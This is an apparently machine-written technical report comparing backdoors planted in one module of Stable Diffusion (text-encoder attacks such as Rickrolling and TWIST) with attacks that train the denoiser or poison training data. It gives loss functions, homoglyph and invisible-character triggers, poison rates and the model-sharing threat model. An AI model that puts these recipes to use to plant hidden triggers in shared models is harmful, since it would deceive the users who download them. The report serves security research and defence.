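# Backdoors in one module of a diffusion model, compared with poisoning the whole model

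## The parts of a text-to-image model and what a backdoor in it does

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a signal chosen by the attacker. The model draws what the user asked for on every other prompt, so ordinary use gives little reason to suspect a backdoor. An attacker can plant one by retraining the whole model. But the model consists of several networks with separate jobs, and researchers have found that changing one network, or a small part of one, can be enough.

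Much of the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) note in *Tuning Just Enough* that most earlier work on backdoors in text encoders used version 1.5, which RunwayML released in 2022. Newer models are larger and some have several text encoders, but it is still easiest to see how the parts fit together in version 1.5.

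### From prompt to picture

A tokenizer splits a prompt such as "A dog on the bench" into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pads the list to a fixed length of 77. The first network, the text encoder, then converts each token into a vector of 768 numbers, called an embedding. This encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. The embeddings form a matrix of 77 rows and 768 columns, which is the only information about the prompt that the rest of the model receives.

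The picture begins as random numbers. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) proposed running the diffusion process on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, because working on pixels was slow and took a lot of computation. In version 1.5, an image of 512 by 512 pixels corresponds to a latent of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers each, according to *oboro* (2025), a paper on a later image generator. The latent therefore has 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer than the image's 786,432.

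The denoiser, a large network of the U-Net type, takes the noisy latent and estimates the noise in it. A fixed formula subtracts part of that estimate, and the cycle repeats, typically for some tens of steps. The denoiser reads the prompt through its cross-attention layers. At each of these layers it computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V .$$

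The queries $Q$ come from the latent, one for each position in the picture. The layer computes the keys $K$ and values $V$ by multiplying the prompt's embeddings by two learned matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$. It compares every query with every key, divides the results by the square root of the vectors' dimension $d$ to keep them in range, and uses a softmax to turn them into weights that add up to one. Each position then receives a mixture of the values, combined using these weights. A region where the dog is taking shape can therefore draw much more on the embedding of "dog" than on that of "bench".

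At each step $t$, the denoiser estimates the noise in the latent $z_t$ twice, once with the prompt's embeddings $c$ and once with the embeddings $\varnothing$ of an empty text. The sampler combines the two estimates $\hat\epsilon$ as $w\,\hat\epsilon(z_t,t,c)-(w-1)\,\hat\epsilon(z_t,t,\varnothing)$, where $w$ is the guidance scale. A larger $w$ amplifies any difference the prompt makes. After the last step, an image decoder expands the latent into pixels.

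| Part | Job | Weights | Share of all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | Prompt to embeddings | 123,060,480 | 11.5% |
| Denoiser | Noise to clean latent, guided by the embeddings | 859,520,964 | 80.6% |
| Image autoencoder | Pixels to latent and back | 83,653,863 | 7.8% |
| Whole model | | 1,066,235,307 | 100% |

The first two counts appear in *LightFair* (2025), a paper on removing social bias from text encoders. The autoencoder's count and the total come from a post on the fast.ai forum, *Stable Diffusion Parameter Budget Allocation*. Generating an image from text needs only the decoding half of the autoencoder, which has about 50 million weights.

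The parts differ even more in running time than in size. In *SnapFusion*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) timed version 1.5 on an iPhone 14 Pro. The text encoder took 8 milliseconds, 50 steps of the denoiser took about 85 seconds, and the decoder took 0.37 seconds. Running times on a phone don't directly show how much computation training needs, but an attack that trains the text encoder without running the denoiser avoids nearly all of the model's computation.

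The denoiser learns its job from captioned images, by minimising the ordinary denoising loss that Rombach and colleagues set out:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}(x),\,y,\,\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1),\,t}\Big[\big\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,\,t,\,\tau(y)\big)\big\rVert_2^2\Big].$$

- $x$ is a training image and $y$ its caption.
- $\mathcal{E}(x)$ is the latent that the image encoder makes from $x$.
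- $\epsilon$ is random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
- $t$ is a randomly drawn time step, which sets how much noise goes into the latent.
- $z_t$ is the latent after the noise has gone in.
- $\tau(y)$ is the text encoder's output for the caption.
- $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser, with weights $\theta$, and its output is an estimate of the noise.
- $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2^2$ is the sum of the squared errors, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over all these random draws.

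Training adds known noise to a picture and penalises the denoiser for predicting that noise wrongly. Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder and the denoiser together on this loss. For Stable Diffusion, however, CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, by the developers of the first releases, describes the text encoder as fixed and pretrained. The denoiser therefore learned to rely on an encoder that somebody else had made, and nothing in the finished model checks whether its encoder is still the one used in training.

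### What the backdoor does

Chen and colleagues illustrate a backdoor with the dog on the bench. Their altered model draws the dog from the original prompt, but it draws a bird on the bench when they replace a Latin "o" in the prompt with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same. The Cyrillic letter is the trigger, the input signal that sets off the backdoor, and the bird is the target, the output the attacker wants.

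The letters look the same to a reader, but a computer stores them as different characters, so the tokenizer turns them into different tokens. In this example the attacker has altered only the text encoder. When the Cyrillic letter is present, the altered encoder produces embeddings close to those that an unaltered encoder would produce for a bird on a bench. The unaltered denoiser then works normally, but the embeddings it receives don't match the prompt. An attacker could also leave the encoder alone and change how the denoiser uses the embeddings, for instance by altering $W_K$ and $W_V$.

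Backdoor targets vary in scope. In *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences for diffusion models, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) sort them into five types: a fixed image, a patch stamped onto the picture, an added object, a replaced object, and an added style. Chen and colleagues also study targets that replace the user's whole prompt with another scene, and targets that change only an action, such as what two figures are doing to each other. The type of target affects how hard an attack is and how it should be scored. For example, an object swap succeeds fully only if the image keeps the rest of what the user asked for, which a fixed-image target doesn't require.

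Whatever the target, the attacker wants the model to produce it when a prompt contains the trigger and to respond to clean prompts as it did before. Preserving the clean outputs distinguishes a backdoor from mere damage, and it matters to the attacker because people would soon stop using a model that produced bad images from clean prompts.

### Who the attacker is

The usual attacker in this literature downloads an open model, changes its weights and shares it again. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) was the first work to plant backdoors in the pretrained text encoder of such a model. It considers users who download models from sharing platforms such as Hugging Face and run them by following online tutorials. The attacker has a clean copy of the encoder and some ordinary English text, but does not have the encoder's original training data or know what system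 the victim will load it into. Chen and colleagues assume much the same, with access to one or more text encoders and to no other part of the model.

After changing the weights, the attacker still needs a victim to load the altered file. Open image models are unusually exposed to this because users routinely swap individual components. Struppek and colleagues add that applications tend to use a pretrained text encoder without the further training that might weaken the backdoor.

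The attacker also needs the victim to use a prompt that contains the trigger. Without it the backdoor does nothing, and the attacker can't alter anything on the victim's machine once the file is there. Both papers point to two possible sources of the trigger, prompts that users copy from strangers and tools that rewrite prompts automatically. This requirement limits the usefulness of triggers that nobody would type by accident, such as a Cyrillic letter in an English sentence. It matters much less when the trigger is an ordinary word or a name, which the victim may well type anyway, although a common trigger also gives the victim more chances to notice that something is wrong.

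Poisoning training data is a different attack, in which the attacker slips manipulated samples into a dataset that somebody else will train on. In the notation of Struppek and colleagues, the victim trains on $\widetilde{X}_{train}=X_{train}\cup\widetilde{X}$, where $X_{train}$ is the clean data and $\widetilde{X}$ is a relatively small manipulated set, and so produces a poisoned model. This attacker does not change the weights directly, cannot choose the training loss and cannot be sure that the samples will survive filtering. An attacker who shares an altered model does the training and can test the result before releasing it. Despite its name, "full-model poisoning" usually refers to this second kind of attack, where the attacker plants a backdoor by training all the weights instead of changing one module.

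### How researchers measure a backdoor

The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts whose images show the target, according to a stated classifier. Chen and colleagues trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each target object and each target style. For whole scenes and actions, they asked a visual question-answering model a yes-or-no question about the image. They report a rate of zero for the untouched model, which is a useful check because false positives would inflate every figure.

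Two other measures concern clean prompts. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares a large set of generated images with a set of real ones. A standard network turns each image into a vector of features, and the distance is

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert_2^2+\text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average feature vectors of the real and the generated images, $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are their covariance matrices (how the features vary together), and $\text{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better. FID shows whether the pictures as a group still look like photographs, and it can stay low even if the model has stopped following prompts.

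The CLIP score on clean prompts measures how well the generated images fit their prompts. An untouched CLIP model turns the prompt and the image into one vector each, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, usually multiplied by 100. A higher score means a better fit. Some papers also compute the score between images generated with the trigger and the target's description, as a second measure of the attack's success.

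Absolute values of either measure can't be meaningfully compared across papers. Struppek and colleagues report an FID of 17.05 for the untouched Stable Diffusion 1.4, while Chen and colleagues report 24.46 for the untouched Stable Diffusion 3, a newer and larger model. The change from the clean model in the same paper, on the same prompts, is more informative.

Success rates are even harder to compare across papers. Struppek and colleagues doubted that such a rate suits image generators, since a backdoor's effect on an image is partly a matter of quality and degree, and they relied mainly on similarities between embeddings. Lin and colleagues later showed that the rate can depend heavily on which model scores the images. They planted backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.5 that turn dogs into cats and scored each attack twice, once with a ViT, an image classifier that assigns one label from a preset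 list, and once with the multimodal language model GPT-4o, which was asked whether the target was in the image. For EvilEdit, an attack that edits a few of the denoiser's matrices, the rate was 37.1% with the ViT and 61.1% with GPT-4o. For BadT2I, which trains the denoiser, it rose from 24.8% to 40.3%. For the target-prompt version of the attack by Struppek and colleagues, it rose only from 95.4% to 96.8%.

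The gaps are too uneven for a single correction factor to reconcile them. Lin and colleagues describe the trends under the two judges as similar, and the best and worst attacks are the same under both. But an attack built on the personalisation method DreamBooth scores higher than EvilEdit with the ViT (43.3% to 37.1%) and lower with GPT-4o (51.3% to 61.1%). Since changing the judge can reverse a ranking even when the models are the same, a difference of ten or twenty points between two papers with different judges, prompts and targets is very weak evidence of which attack is stronger.

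An attack with a high success rate can also be easy to notice. Lin and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o check how much of the rest of the prompt survived in triggered images. The target-prompt attack, which replaces the whole scene by design, kept 5.5% of the other content, and EvilEdit kept 85.25%. A user who asked for a dog on a bench would notice the target-prompt attack much sooner, even though its success rate is far higher.

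The text encoder holds less than an eighth of the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and some attacks change far fewer than that. The rest of this report considers what this means for the attacker and the defender. If altering one part is enough, how much less computation, data and access does the attacker need than for training the whole network? And is the defender worse off because so little of the model has changed, or better off because comparing the altered module with a clean copy might expose the change?

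## Training the whole network or the whole denoiser

Researchers often compare single-module attacks with three larger attacks that appeared between December 2022 and June 2023. BadDiffusion places the trigger in the random noise from which a picture starts. VillanDiffusion covers triggers in the noise and in the prompt. BadT2I trains the denoiser of Stable Diffusion to respond to a trigger in the prompt. The three change quite different sets of weights, so not all of them are attacks on the full model.

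### BadDiffusion: a trigger in the starting noise

Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, attacked two models that take no prompt. One produced 32-by-32-pixel images like those in the CIFAR-10 dataset, and the other produced 256-by-256-pixel faces. An attacker triggers the backdoor by adding a pattern, such as a grey box or a pair of glasses, to the starting noise, and the model then produces one fixed target image.

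For the poisoned samples in training, BadDiffusion replaces the usual mixture of image and noise at step $t$ with

$$x'_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y+\big(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\big)\,r+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon ,$$

where $y$ is the target image, $r$ is a training image with the trigger stamped on it, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. The mixture therefore begins as the target and ends as a noisy picture of the trigger. Clean samples keep the ordinary denoising loss. For poisoned samples the loss is $\lVert \epsilon+k_t r-\epsilon_\theta(x'_t,t)\rVert^2$, where $k_t$ is a fixed number for each step. The denoiser learns to count part of the triggered picture as noise, and when the sampler subtracts that estimate step by step, the target is what remains.

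The attack fine-tunes all layers of a pretrained network. Chou and colleagues varied the poison rate, the share of training samples they altered, and measured how closely the triggered output matched the target on a similarity index where 1 means identical. Across ten combinations of trigger and target on CIFAR-10, the index was between 0.27 and 0.65 at a poison rate of 5%, and between 0.92 and 0.99 at 10%. They conclude that 5% is enough in most settings, but their figures better support 10%.

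Clean images seemed to improve. With a stop sign as the trigger and a 10% poison rate, FID (lower is better) was between 7.4 and 7.8, against 14.83 for the pretrained model. The backdoor probably didn't cause this, because the attack also trains the network further on the same clean images that the FID compares it with. The right control would be a model with equal extra training and no poisoned samples. Chou and colleagues report an FID of about 28.59 for that model and call it better than the pretrained model, which can't be right, so the control doesn't show whether the backdoor had any effect. Heavy poisoning could also make clean images clearly worse. With a grey box as the trigger and a 90% poison rate, FID reached 55 for one of the targets.

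BadDiffusion's backdoor can be triggered only by someone who controls the starting noise, which a person typing a prompt usually doesn't. The attack also depends on the sampler, the procedure that turns the denoiser's estimates into a picture. The original sampler adds a little fresh noise at every step, while the faster DDIM sampler can run without adding any. For one backdoor, the mean squared error between output and target was 0.009 with the original sampler and 0.128 with DDIM, close to the 0.148 for a model without the backdoor. Chou and colleagues also found that clipping the estimated image to the valid pixel range at every step could disable the backdoor without harming clean images.

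### VillanDiffusion: noise and text in one framework

A few months later, the same three researchers addressed both limits in *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023). They replaced the fixed coefficients of the mixture with general functions of $t$, so that the formula covers several families of diffusion model. They also showed that BadDiffusion fails with some samplers because the multiple of $r$ in the loss has to be twice as large for a sampler that adds no fresh noise. With this correction, a poison rate of about 10% was enough on CIFAR-10 for all nine sampler configurations they tried. Clipping no longer worked well as a defence, since with most of these samplers it spoiled clean images and left the backdoor in place. On faces, the attack succeeded at a poison rate of 20%, but FID rose by 25% to 85%, an increase they thought longer training could reduce. *TooBad* (2026), another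 attack through the noise, takes its coefficients from *VillanDiffusion*.

Text triggers need a simpler loss. Let $c$ be the embeddings of a clean caption and $c'$ those of the same caption with the trigger added. The loss for one sample is then

$$\eta_c\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2+\eta_p\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(y_t,t,c')\rVert^2 ,$$

where $x_t$ is the caption's own image with noise added, $y_t$ is the target image with noise added, and $\eta_c$ and $\eta_p$ weight the two aims. Both terms are the ordinary denoising loss, and only the pairing of caption and image has changed.

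Chou and colleagues tested ten text triggers on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using captioned faces and captioned Pokémon. They kept the text encoder frozen, so the denoiser could respond to a trigger only through how it already changed the encoder's output. When the embeddings with and without the trigger were very similar, the model tended to produce the target for clean captions too. One trigger word worked well on the face captions, where it changed the embeddings a lot, and badly on the Pokémon captions, where it hardly changed them. An attacker who trains the encoder is less constrained, because training can change how much a trigger affects the embeddings.

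Later papers disagree about which weights VillanDiffusion changes. *BadBlocks* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists it as an attack on the U-Net and the text encoder that affects all 1,066 million weights of Stable Diffusion. Chen and colleagues cite it as using low-rank adapters on the denoiser, which are small pairs of matrices whose products are added to frozen weight matrices.

The original VillanDiffusion paper supports Chen and colleagues. Its text-trigger experiments used low-rank adapters with a frozen text encoder, which makes that form of VillanDiffusion a lightweight attack on a single module. Its noise-trigger experiments used models without a prompt, so neither set trained Stable Diffusion's text encoder. The figure of 1,066 million also doesn't fit its description, since the U-Net and the text encoder together have about 983 million weights and the rest belong to the image autoencoder.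 Wu and colleagues may have run their own version that trains everything, but their entry doesn't describe the published attack.

### BadT2I: training the denoiser on altered pairs

The clearest example of training the whole denoiser comes from Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*. Their attack, BadT2I, trains the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and leaves the text encoder and the autoencoder as they were. The trigger is an addition to the prompt, in most experiments a character that readers can't see. The loss combines two aims:

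$$L=\lambda\,L_{\text{backdoor}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\text{clean}}(z_t,t,c)\big\rVert_2^2\Big].$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{clean}}$ is a frozen copy of the original denoiser and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the terms. The second term penalises differences between the new denoiser's estimate for a clean caption $c$ and the original's, which preserves the model's behaviour on clean prompts.

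The backdoor term depends on the target:

- **A patch.** The training images carry a small picture in the upper left corner and their captions carry the trigger. The ordinary denoising loss then teaches the denoiser to draw the patch.
- **A replaced object.** To turn dogs into cats, the attack takes pictures of cats, changes "cat" to "dog" in their captions and adds the trigger. The denoiser must then match the estimate that the frozen copy makes from the original "cat" caption.
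- **A style.** For a caption with the trigger, the denoiser must match what the frozen copy estimates when the caption asks for, say, an oil painting.

The object and style versions need no specially made pictures, because the frozen copy can already generate a cat or an oil painting. For each object swap, Zhai and colleagues used only 500 captioned images from a public dataset, 250 for each object.

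| Target | Attack success rate | FID on clean prompts (original model: 12.97) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, three pictures | 88.5% to 98.8% | 13.00 to 13.44 |
| Replaced object, two swaps | 65.8% and 73.0% | 12.75 and 12.95 |
| Style, three styles | 60.1% to 75.7% | 13.16 to 13.25 |

Zhai and colleagues trained their own classifiers to evaluate the attacks. They report a 65.8% success rate for turning dogs into cats, well above the rates Lin and colleagues found with either of their judges on version 1.5 of the model. The patch figures are probably more reliable, because it is easy to tell whether a fixed picture appears in a known corner.

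The denoiser had learned more than a link between two words. A prompt with the trigger and the word "puppy" produced a kitten, although "puppy" was not in the training captions. When Zhai and colleagues used a phrase of common words as the trigger, the patch also appeared for prompts that contained only some of those words. They prevented this by changing the clean part of the training.

### What the denoiser can add, and what it costs

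The patch is the clearest example of why an attacker might train the denoiser. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, point out that an attack on the text encoder can produce only images that the model could already generate from a clean prompt. Zhai and colleagues similarly object that such an attack does not change the diffusion process and so has limited control over the image.

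This may be slightly too strong as a strict rule, because an altered encoder could also output embeddings that no real prompt would produce. But it still could not teach the denoiser to draw a picture it can't already draw. A prompt can ask for a cat, but no wording reliably produces one particular photograph of a cat, or the same 128-by-128-pixel landscape in the upper left corner of every image. An attacker who wants an exact image or patch therefore has good reason to change the denoiser. This advantage largely disappears for objects and styles the model can already produce, and BadT2I also did worse on these targets.

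Estimates of how much these attacks degrade clean images vary widely. BadT2I raised FID by at most 0.47, or 3.6%. Wu and colleagues report that FID worsened by 73.4% under an unnamed attack on the U-Net, and by 4.3% when they trained only a few of its blocks at the same poison rate. The loss term that preserves clean behaviour probably explains much of the gap between 3.6% and 73.4%. When Zhai and colleagues compared patch attacks with and without that term, those with it always had better FID and reproduced the patch more accurately. Wu and colleagues trained their blocks on the plain denoising loss. Their result therefore suggests that changing fewer weights protects clean images when the loss doesn't, but it is not good evidence that training the whole denoiser must degrade them.

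### Whether the backdoor survives further training

People who download an image model often train it further on their own pictures, which might erase a backdoor by accident. Zhai and colleagues tested this on a model whose backdoor made it draw a landscape patch. The backdoor survived 10,000 steps of ordinary further training, after which the mean squared error between the patch in the output and the intended one was only 0.068.

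They then repeated the training with the trigger inserted into some captions of ordinary images without the patch. When the trigger stood at random positions, the backdoor weakened gradually. When it stood at the beginning of the caption, where the attacker had put it, the error quickly rose to the level of a clean model. A defender who knows the trigger and its position can therefore remove this backdoor by training, but finding them is difficult.

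The test covered only the patch, which is the target BadT2I plants most reliably. The further training used the same public dataset as the attack. The test therefore leaves open whether object or style backdoors last as long, and what happens when a user trains on a narrow collection of pictures. Still, it shows that someone who buys or downloads a model can't rely on routine fine-tuning to remove a backdoor.

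### Three meanings of "full-model poisoning"

The attacker in BadT2I runs the training and chooses the loss, although the paper's title includes "data poisoning". In SilentBadDiffusion, by Wang and colleagues, the attacker can do neither and only adds captioned images to a dataset that the victim will use. In their scenario, the attacker owns the copyright in a picture and wants the victim's model to reproduce it, as grounds for a lawsuit.

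The method splits the picture to be copied into about five elements and places each in a different, harmless-looking image whose caption names the element, so no poisoned image contains the whole picture. A model trained on these images can recombine the elements when a prompt names them all, so the trigger is an ordinary description. Wang and colleagues counted an output as a copy if an automatic copy detector scored its similarity above 0.5.

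With Stable Diffusion 1.4 and target images from the image generator Midjourney, 17% of triggered images were copies when poisoned images made up 5% of the training data, and 48% were copies when they made up 10%. With about 118 poisoned images, the copy rate fell from 25% when the dataset had 5,000 clean images to 1.1% when it had 60,000. The lower rate may be enough for a lawsuit, which needs only one good example, but it is too low for an attacker who wants the backdoor to work every time. More capable models were easier to attack. At a 10% poison rate, the copy rate rose from 18% for version 1.1 to 48% for version 1.4.

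"Full-model poisoning" can therefore refer to three different situations:

| What the term covers | Example | Who trains | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training every weight | BadDiffusion | The attacker | All layers of a model that takes no prompt |
| Training the denoiser alone | BadT2I | The attacker | About 860 million of Stable Diffusion's 1,066 million |
| Poisoning the data | SilentBadDiffusion | The victim | Whichever weights the victim chooses to train |

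None of these attacks trained every weight of a text-to-image model. Chen and colleagues use "full fine-tuning" in another sense, to mean training all of the text encoders in Stable Diffusion 3. The whole of Stable Diffusion 1.5 is only about a quarter larger than its denoiser, so using one or the other as the baseline makes little difference to a count of changed weights. A paper makes a far larger error when it counts VillanDiffusion's adapters as a billion trained weights.

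## Changing only the text encoder

The attack by Struppek and colleagues, which later papers call Rickrolling, trains all 123 million weights of the text encoder and leaves the denoiser unchanged. Later attacks change far less. One changes a single matrix inside the encoder, and another changes only the vector of one new token.

### How Rickrolling trains the encoder

Rickrolling begins with two copies of the same pretrained encoder. One copy, the teacher, stays frozen. The attacker trains the other copy, the student, which becomes the poisoned encoder. Struppek and colleagues use two losses for this. The backdoor loss moves prompts with the trigger towards the target:

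$$L_{\text{backdoor}}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{v\in X} d\big(E(y_t),\,\tilde E(v\oplus t)\big).$$

- $X$ is a batch of ordinary captions and $v$ is one of them.
- $v\oplus t$ is the same caption with the trigger $t$ inserted.
- $y_t$ is a text that describes the target.
- $E$ is the teacher and $\tilde E$ the student.
- $d$ measures how far apart two embeddings are.

The utility loss holds clean prompts in place. It gives the same caption $w$, from a separate batch $X'$, to both encoders and penalises any difference:

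$$L_{\text{utility}}=\frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{w\in X'} d\big(E(w),\,\tilde E(w)\big).$$

The student minimises $L_{\text{utility}}+\beta L_{\text{backdoor}}$, where $\beta$ weights the backdoor loss. For $d$, Struppek and colleagues used negative cosine similarity, which is lowest when two vectors point in the same direction. Mean squared error worked about as well, so the attack does not depend on using cosine similarity.

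Suppose the target is a white teapot. The teacher encodes "A white teapot", the student encodes "A dog on the bench" with the trigger inserted, and training changes the student until the two outputs nearly match. Training also makes the student match the teacher on captions without the trigger, with both encoding the same caption.

The choice of $y_t$ gives two versions of the attack. In the target-prompt version, $y_t$ is the same text for every caption, so the student maps all triggered prompts to nearly the same embedding and the user's own request is lost. In the target-attribute version, $y_t$ is the original caption with one word replaced by an attribute such as "black and white photo". The student learns to treat the word containing the trigger as that attribute, while the rest of the prompt keeps its meaning. The trigger can also be an everyday word. Struppek and colleagues tied "male"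 to extra attributes, which adds a hidden bias to images that otherwise look as the user would expect.

### Why it needs no pictures and no denoiser

Both losses compare the outputs of two text encoders, without using images or the denoiser. The attacker doesn't need examples of the target, because the teacher already turns any written description into the embeddings that Stable Diffusion's denoiser was trained to follow. If the student reproduced those embeddings exactly, the denoiser would receive the same input as if the user had typed the target, and would generate the same image from the same starting noise.

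The training data can therefore be any collection of English sentences. Struppek and colleagues used captions from a public image dataset, and a different set of captions gave nearly identical results. Planting one backdoor took them less than two minutes. They contrast this with an earlier attack on CLIP's image encoder, which required retraining all of CLIP and took hundreds of GPU hours.

Since the attack doesn't involve a particular denoiser, the poisoned encoder also works outside image generation. Struppek and colleagues put an encoder with 32 backdoors into a search engine that finds pictures by comparing embeddings. They repeated a query about a boat on a lake, changing a single character each time, and the search returned pictures close to the 32 hidden targets.

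### What the tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 found

In their main experiments, Struppek and colleagues planted target-prompt backdoors in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. To test whether the encoder still processed ordinary words correctly, they paired it with CLIP's unmodified image encoder and used the pair to label photographs from ImageNet-V2, a standard set of test images.

| Encoder | FID on clean prompts | ImageNet accuracy | Similarity of triggered prompts to the target |
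|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 17.05 | 69.82% | 0.22 |
| One backdoor | 17.54 | 69.24% | 0.89 |
| Trained with the utility loss alone | 17.68 | 69.11% | 0.26 |
| Trained with the backdoor loss alone | 155.49 | 2.21% | 0.99 |

The small drop in quality comes from training the encoder further, and the backdoor adds nothing measurable. The backdoored encoder's FID was about 3% higher and its accuracy about half a percentage point lower, but an encoder that went through the same training without the backdoor loss did slightly worse on both measures. Training still needs the utility loss, because without it the student learned the target almost perfectly but lost nearly everything else.

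FID alone would have been a poor measure of the damage. When Struppek and colleagues gave the backdoor loss much more weight, FID improved to 16.39, better than the untouched model's, while ImageNet accuracy fell to 65.77%. The images still looked like photographs, but the encoder was worse at telling words apart. Averages over general prompts can also miss damage close to the target. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) found such damage in prompts that contained no trigger.

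Struppek and colleagues inserted one trigger into each of a set of ordinary captions and measured how well the resulting images matched the hidden target. The images had a CLIP score of 30.8, compared with 15.7 for images from the encoder trained without the backdoor loss. Images that the clean model generated from the target prompts themselves scored 30.3. That score covers 35 targets and the other two scores cover only five, so the match is approximate. Still, the trigger seems to work about as well as typing the target prompt openly. This fits the success rates above 95% that Lin and colleagues later measured for the same version of the attack.

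Struppek and colleagues put up to 32 backdoors in one encoder, each with its own trigger. As they added target-prompt backdoors, the encodings of triggered prompts clustered less tightly around their targets and ImageNet accuracy fell slightly, but the triggers still produced the intended images. Attribute backdoors interfered with each other even less, and their scores hardly changed as the number grew. This may be because an attribute backdoor moves a prompt's encoding only a short way, while a target-prompt backdoor has to move every possible prompt to the same place.

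### Where it fails

Struppek and colleagues report two kinds of failure. A target-prompt backdoor sometimes leaves traces of the original request in the picture, particularly when the trigger is in an extra keyword added to the prompt. In some cases, they had to change more than one character in the prompt to remove these traces. Attribute backdoors sometimes fail to substantially change the appearance of subjects with a very distinctive look, such as celebrities.

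The student's embeddings also stayed further from the teacher's for long, elaborate target prompts than for short ones, although the images still followed the target. Struppek and colleagues expected other encoders to be just as vulnerable but tested only CLIP. Chen and colleagues later investigated this with Stable Diffusion 3, which has several text encoders.

An encoder attack can't teach the denoiser to draw anything new, because the target in the backdoor loss, $E(y_t)$, is only the clean encoder's embedding of a written description. Struppek and colleagues therefore see a possible defence: if developers keep certain content out of the denoiser's training data, backdoors that target this content fail. They add that such filtering is difficult for datasets too large for people to check.

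Rickrolling also cannot make the model reproduce one exact picture. *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2024) does this by altering both the text encoder and the denoiser. The encoder turns the trigger into a special embedding, and the denoiser is trained to draw one stored picture whenever it receives that embedding. With both parts altered, the output's structural similarity to the stored picture was about 0.94 to 0.95, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.11 when the altered denoiser was used with a clean encoder. To get the exact picture, the attacker therefore has to train the denoiser as well, and the victim has to combine both altered files.

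### Removing a concept with the same training

Struppek and colleagues also used the attribute version to make a model safer. They took words associated with nudity as the triggers and an empty text as the target, so the encoder learned to encode a prompt as if those words were missing. In their examples, the model then generated no explicit images from prompts written to produce them. The same method could remove people's names or violent content.

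The method works only on the words it is trained on. A prompt about taking a shower could still lead to nudity, because it implies the concept without naming it. The evidence consists of example images, with no count of how often the method fails. The training is the same whether the purpose is safety or sabotage, so someone who finds that a downloaded encoder differs from the clean copy can conclude only that somebody changed it.

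### TWIST: editing one matrix

Rickrolling adjusts every weight in the encoder, but changing most of them may be unnecessary. *TWIST* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changes a single matrix. The idea comes from research on language models, which found that certain middle layers work like a lookup table, taking in a vector that represents a subject and returning facts about that subject. A small change to such a layer can rewrite one entry while barely affecting the others.

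Each layer of the text encoder has an attention step, which mixes information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. TWIST adds the product of two vectors, $u$ and $v$, to one weight matrix $W$ in a feed-forward network. For an incoming vector $x$, the new output is

$$(W+uv^{\top})\,x = Wx+\langle v,x\rangle\,u .$$

The number $\langle v,x\rangle$ measures how closely $x$ lines up with $v$. The attacker wants it to be large when $x$ comes from the trigger and close to zero otherwise. When it is large, the layer adds a multiple of $u$ to its usual output, and the remaining layers turn the result into embeddings close to the target's. For other inputs, the added term is almost zero.

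To find the two vectors, TWIST places the trigger word $s$ in a handful of short phrases $c$ and minimises

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\big\lVert \tilde E(c(s))-E(y_t)\big\rVert_2^2+\lambda R ,$$

where $C$ is the set of phrases, $R$ penalises large changes and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. The first term does the same job as Rickrolling's backdoor loss. But there is no utility loss, and the attack never looks at clean prompts. Their protection comes only from the change being small and narrow.

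Li and colleagues call the method free of training and data. It uses no dataset, but it does run an optimisation, and the phrases serve as a very small substitute for data. Their comparison also overstates the saving in data, because they list 635,561 samples for Rickrolling, whereas Struppek and colleagues planted single backdoors with 16,000 captions, clean and triggered combined.

The altered matrix has 768 by 3,072 entries, or 2.36 million weights, which is about 1.9% of the encoder and 0.2% of the whole model. The attack adds less information than that, because two vectors, one of 768 numbers and one of 3,072, determine the whole change. Together they contain 3,840 numbers.

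### How well the edit works

Li and colleagues compared TWIST with their own runs of three earlier attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The success rates, measured with a ViT image classifier, are averages over four object swaps, such as dogs into cats and cars into cows. The FID figures also include a fifth backdoor, which changes a style.

| Attack | Weights changed | Attack success rate | FID on clean prompts (original model: 23.80) |
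|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 123 million | 90.35% | 24.83 |
| Personalization | 860 million | 74.60% | 28.49 |
| EvilEdit | 19.2 million | 12.75% | 23.86 |
| TWIST | 2.36 million | 91.00% | 24.17 |

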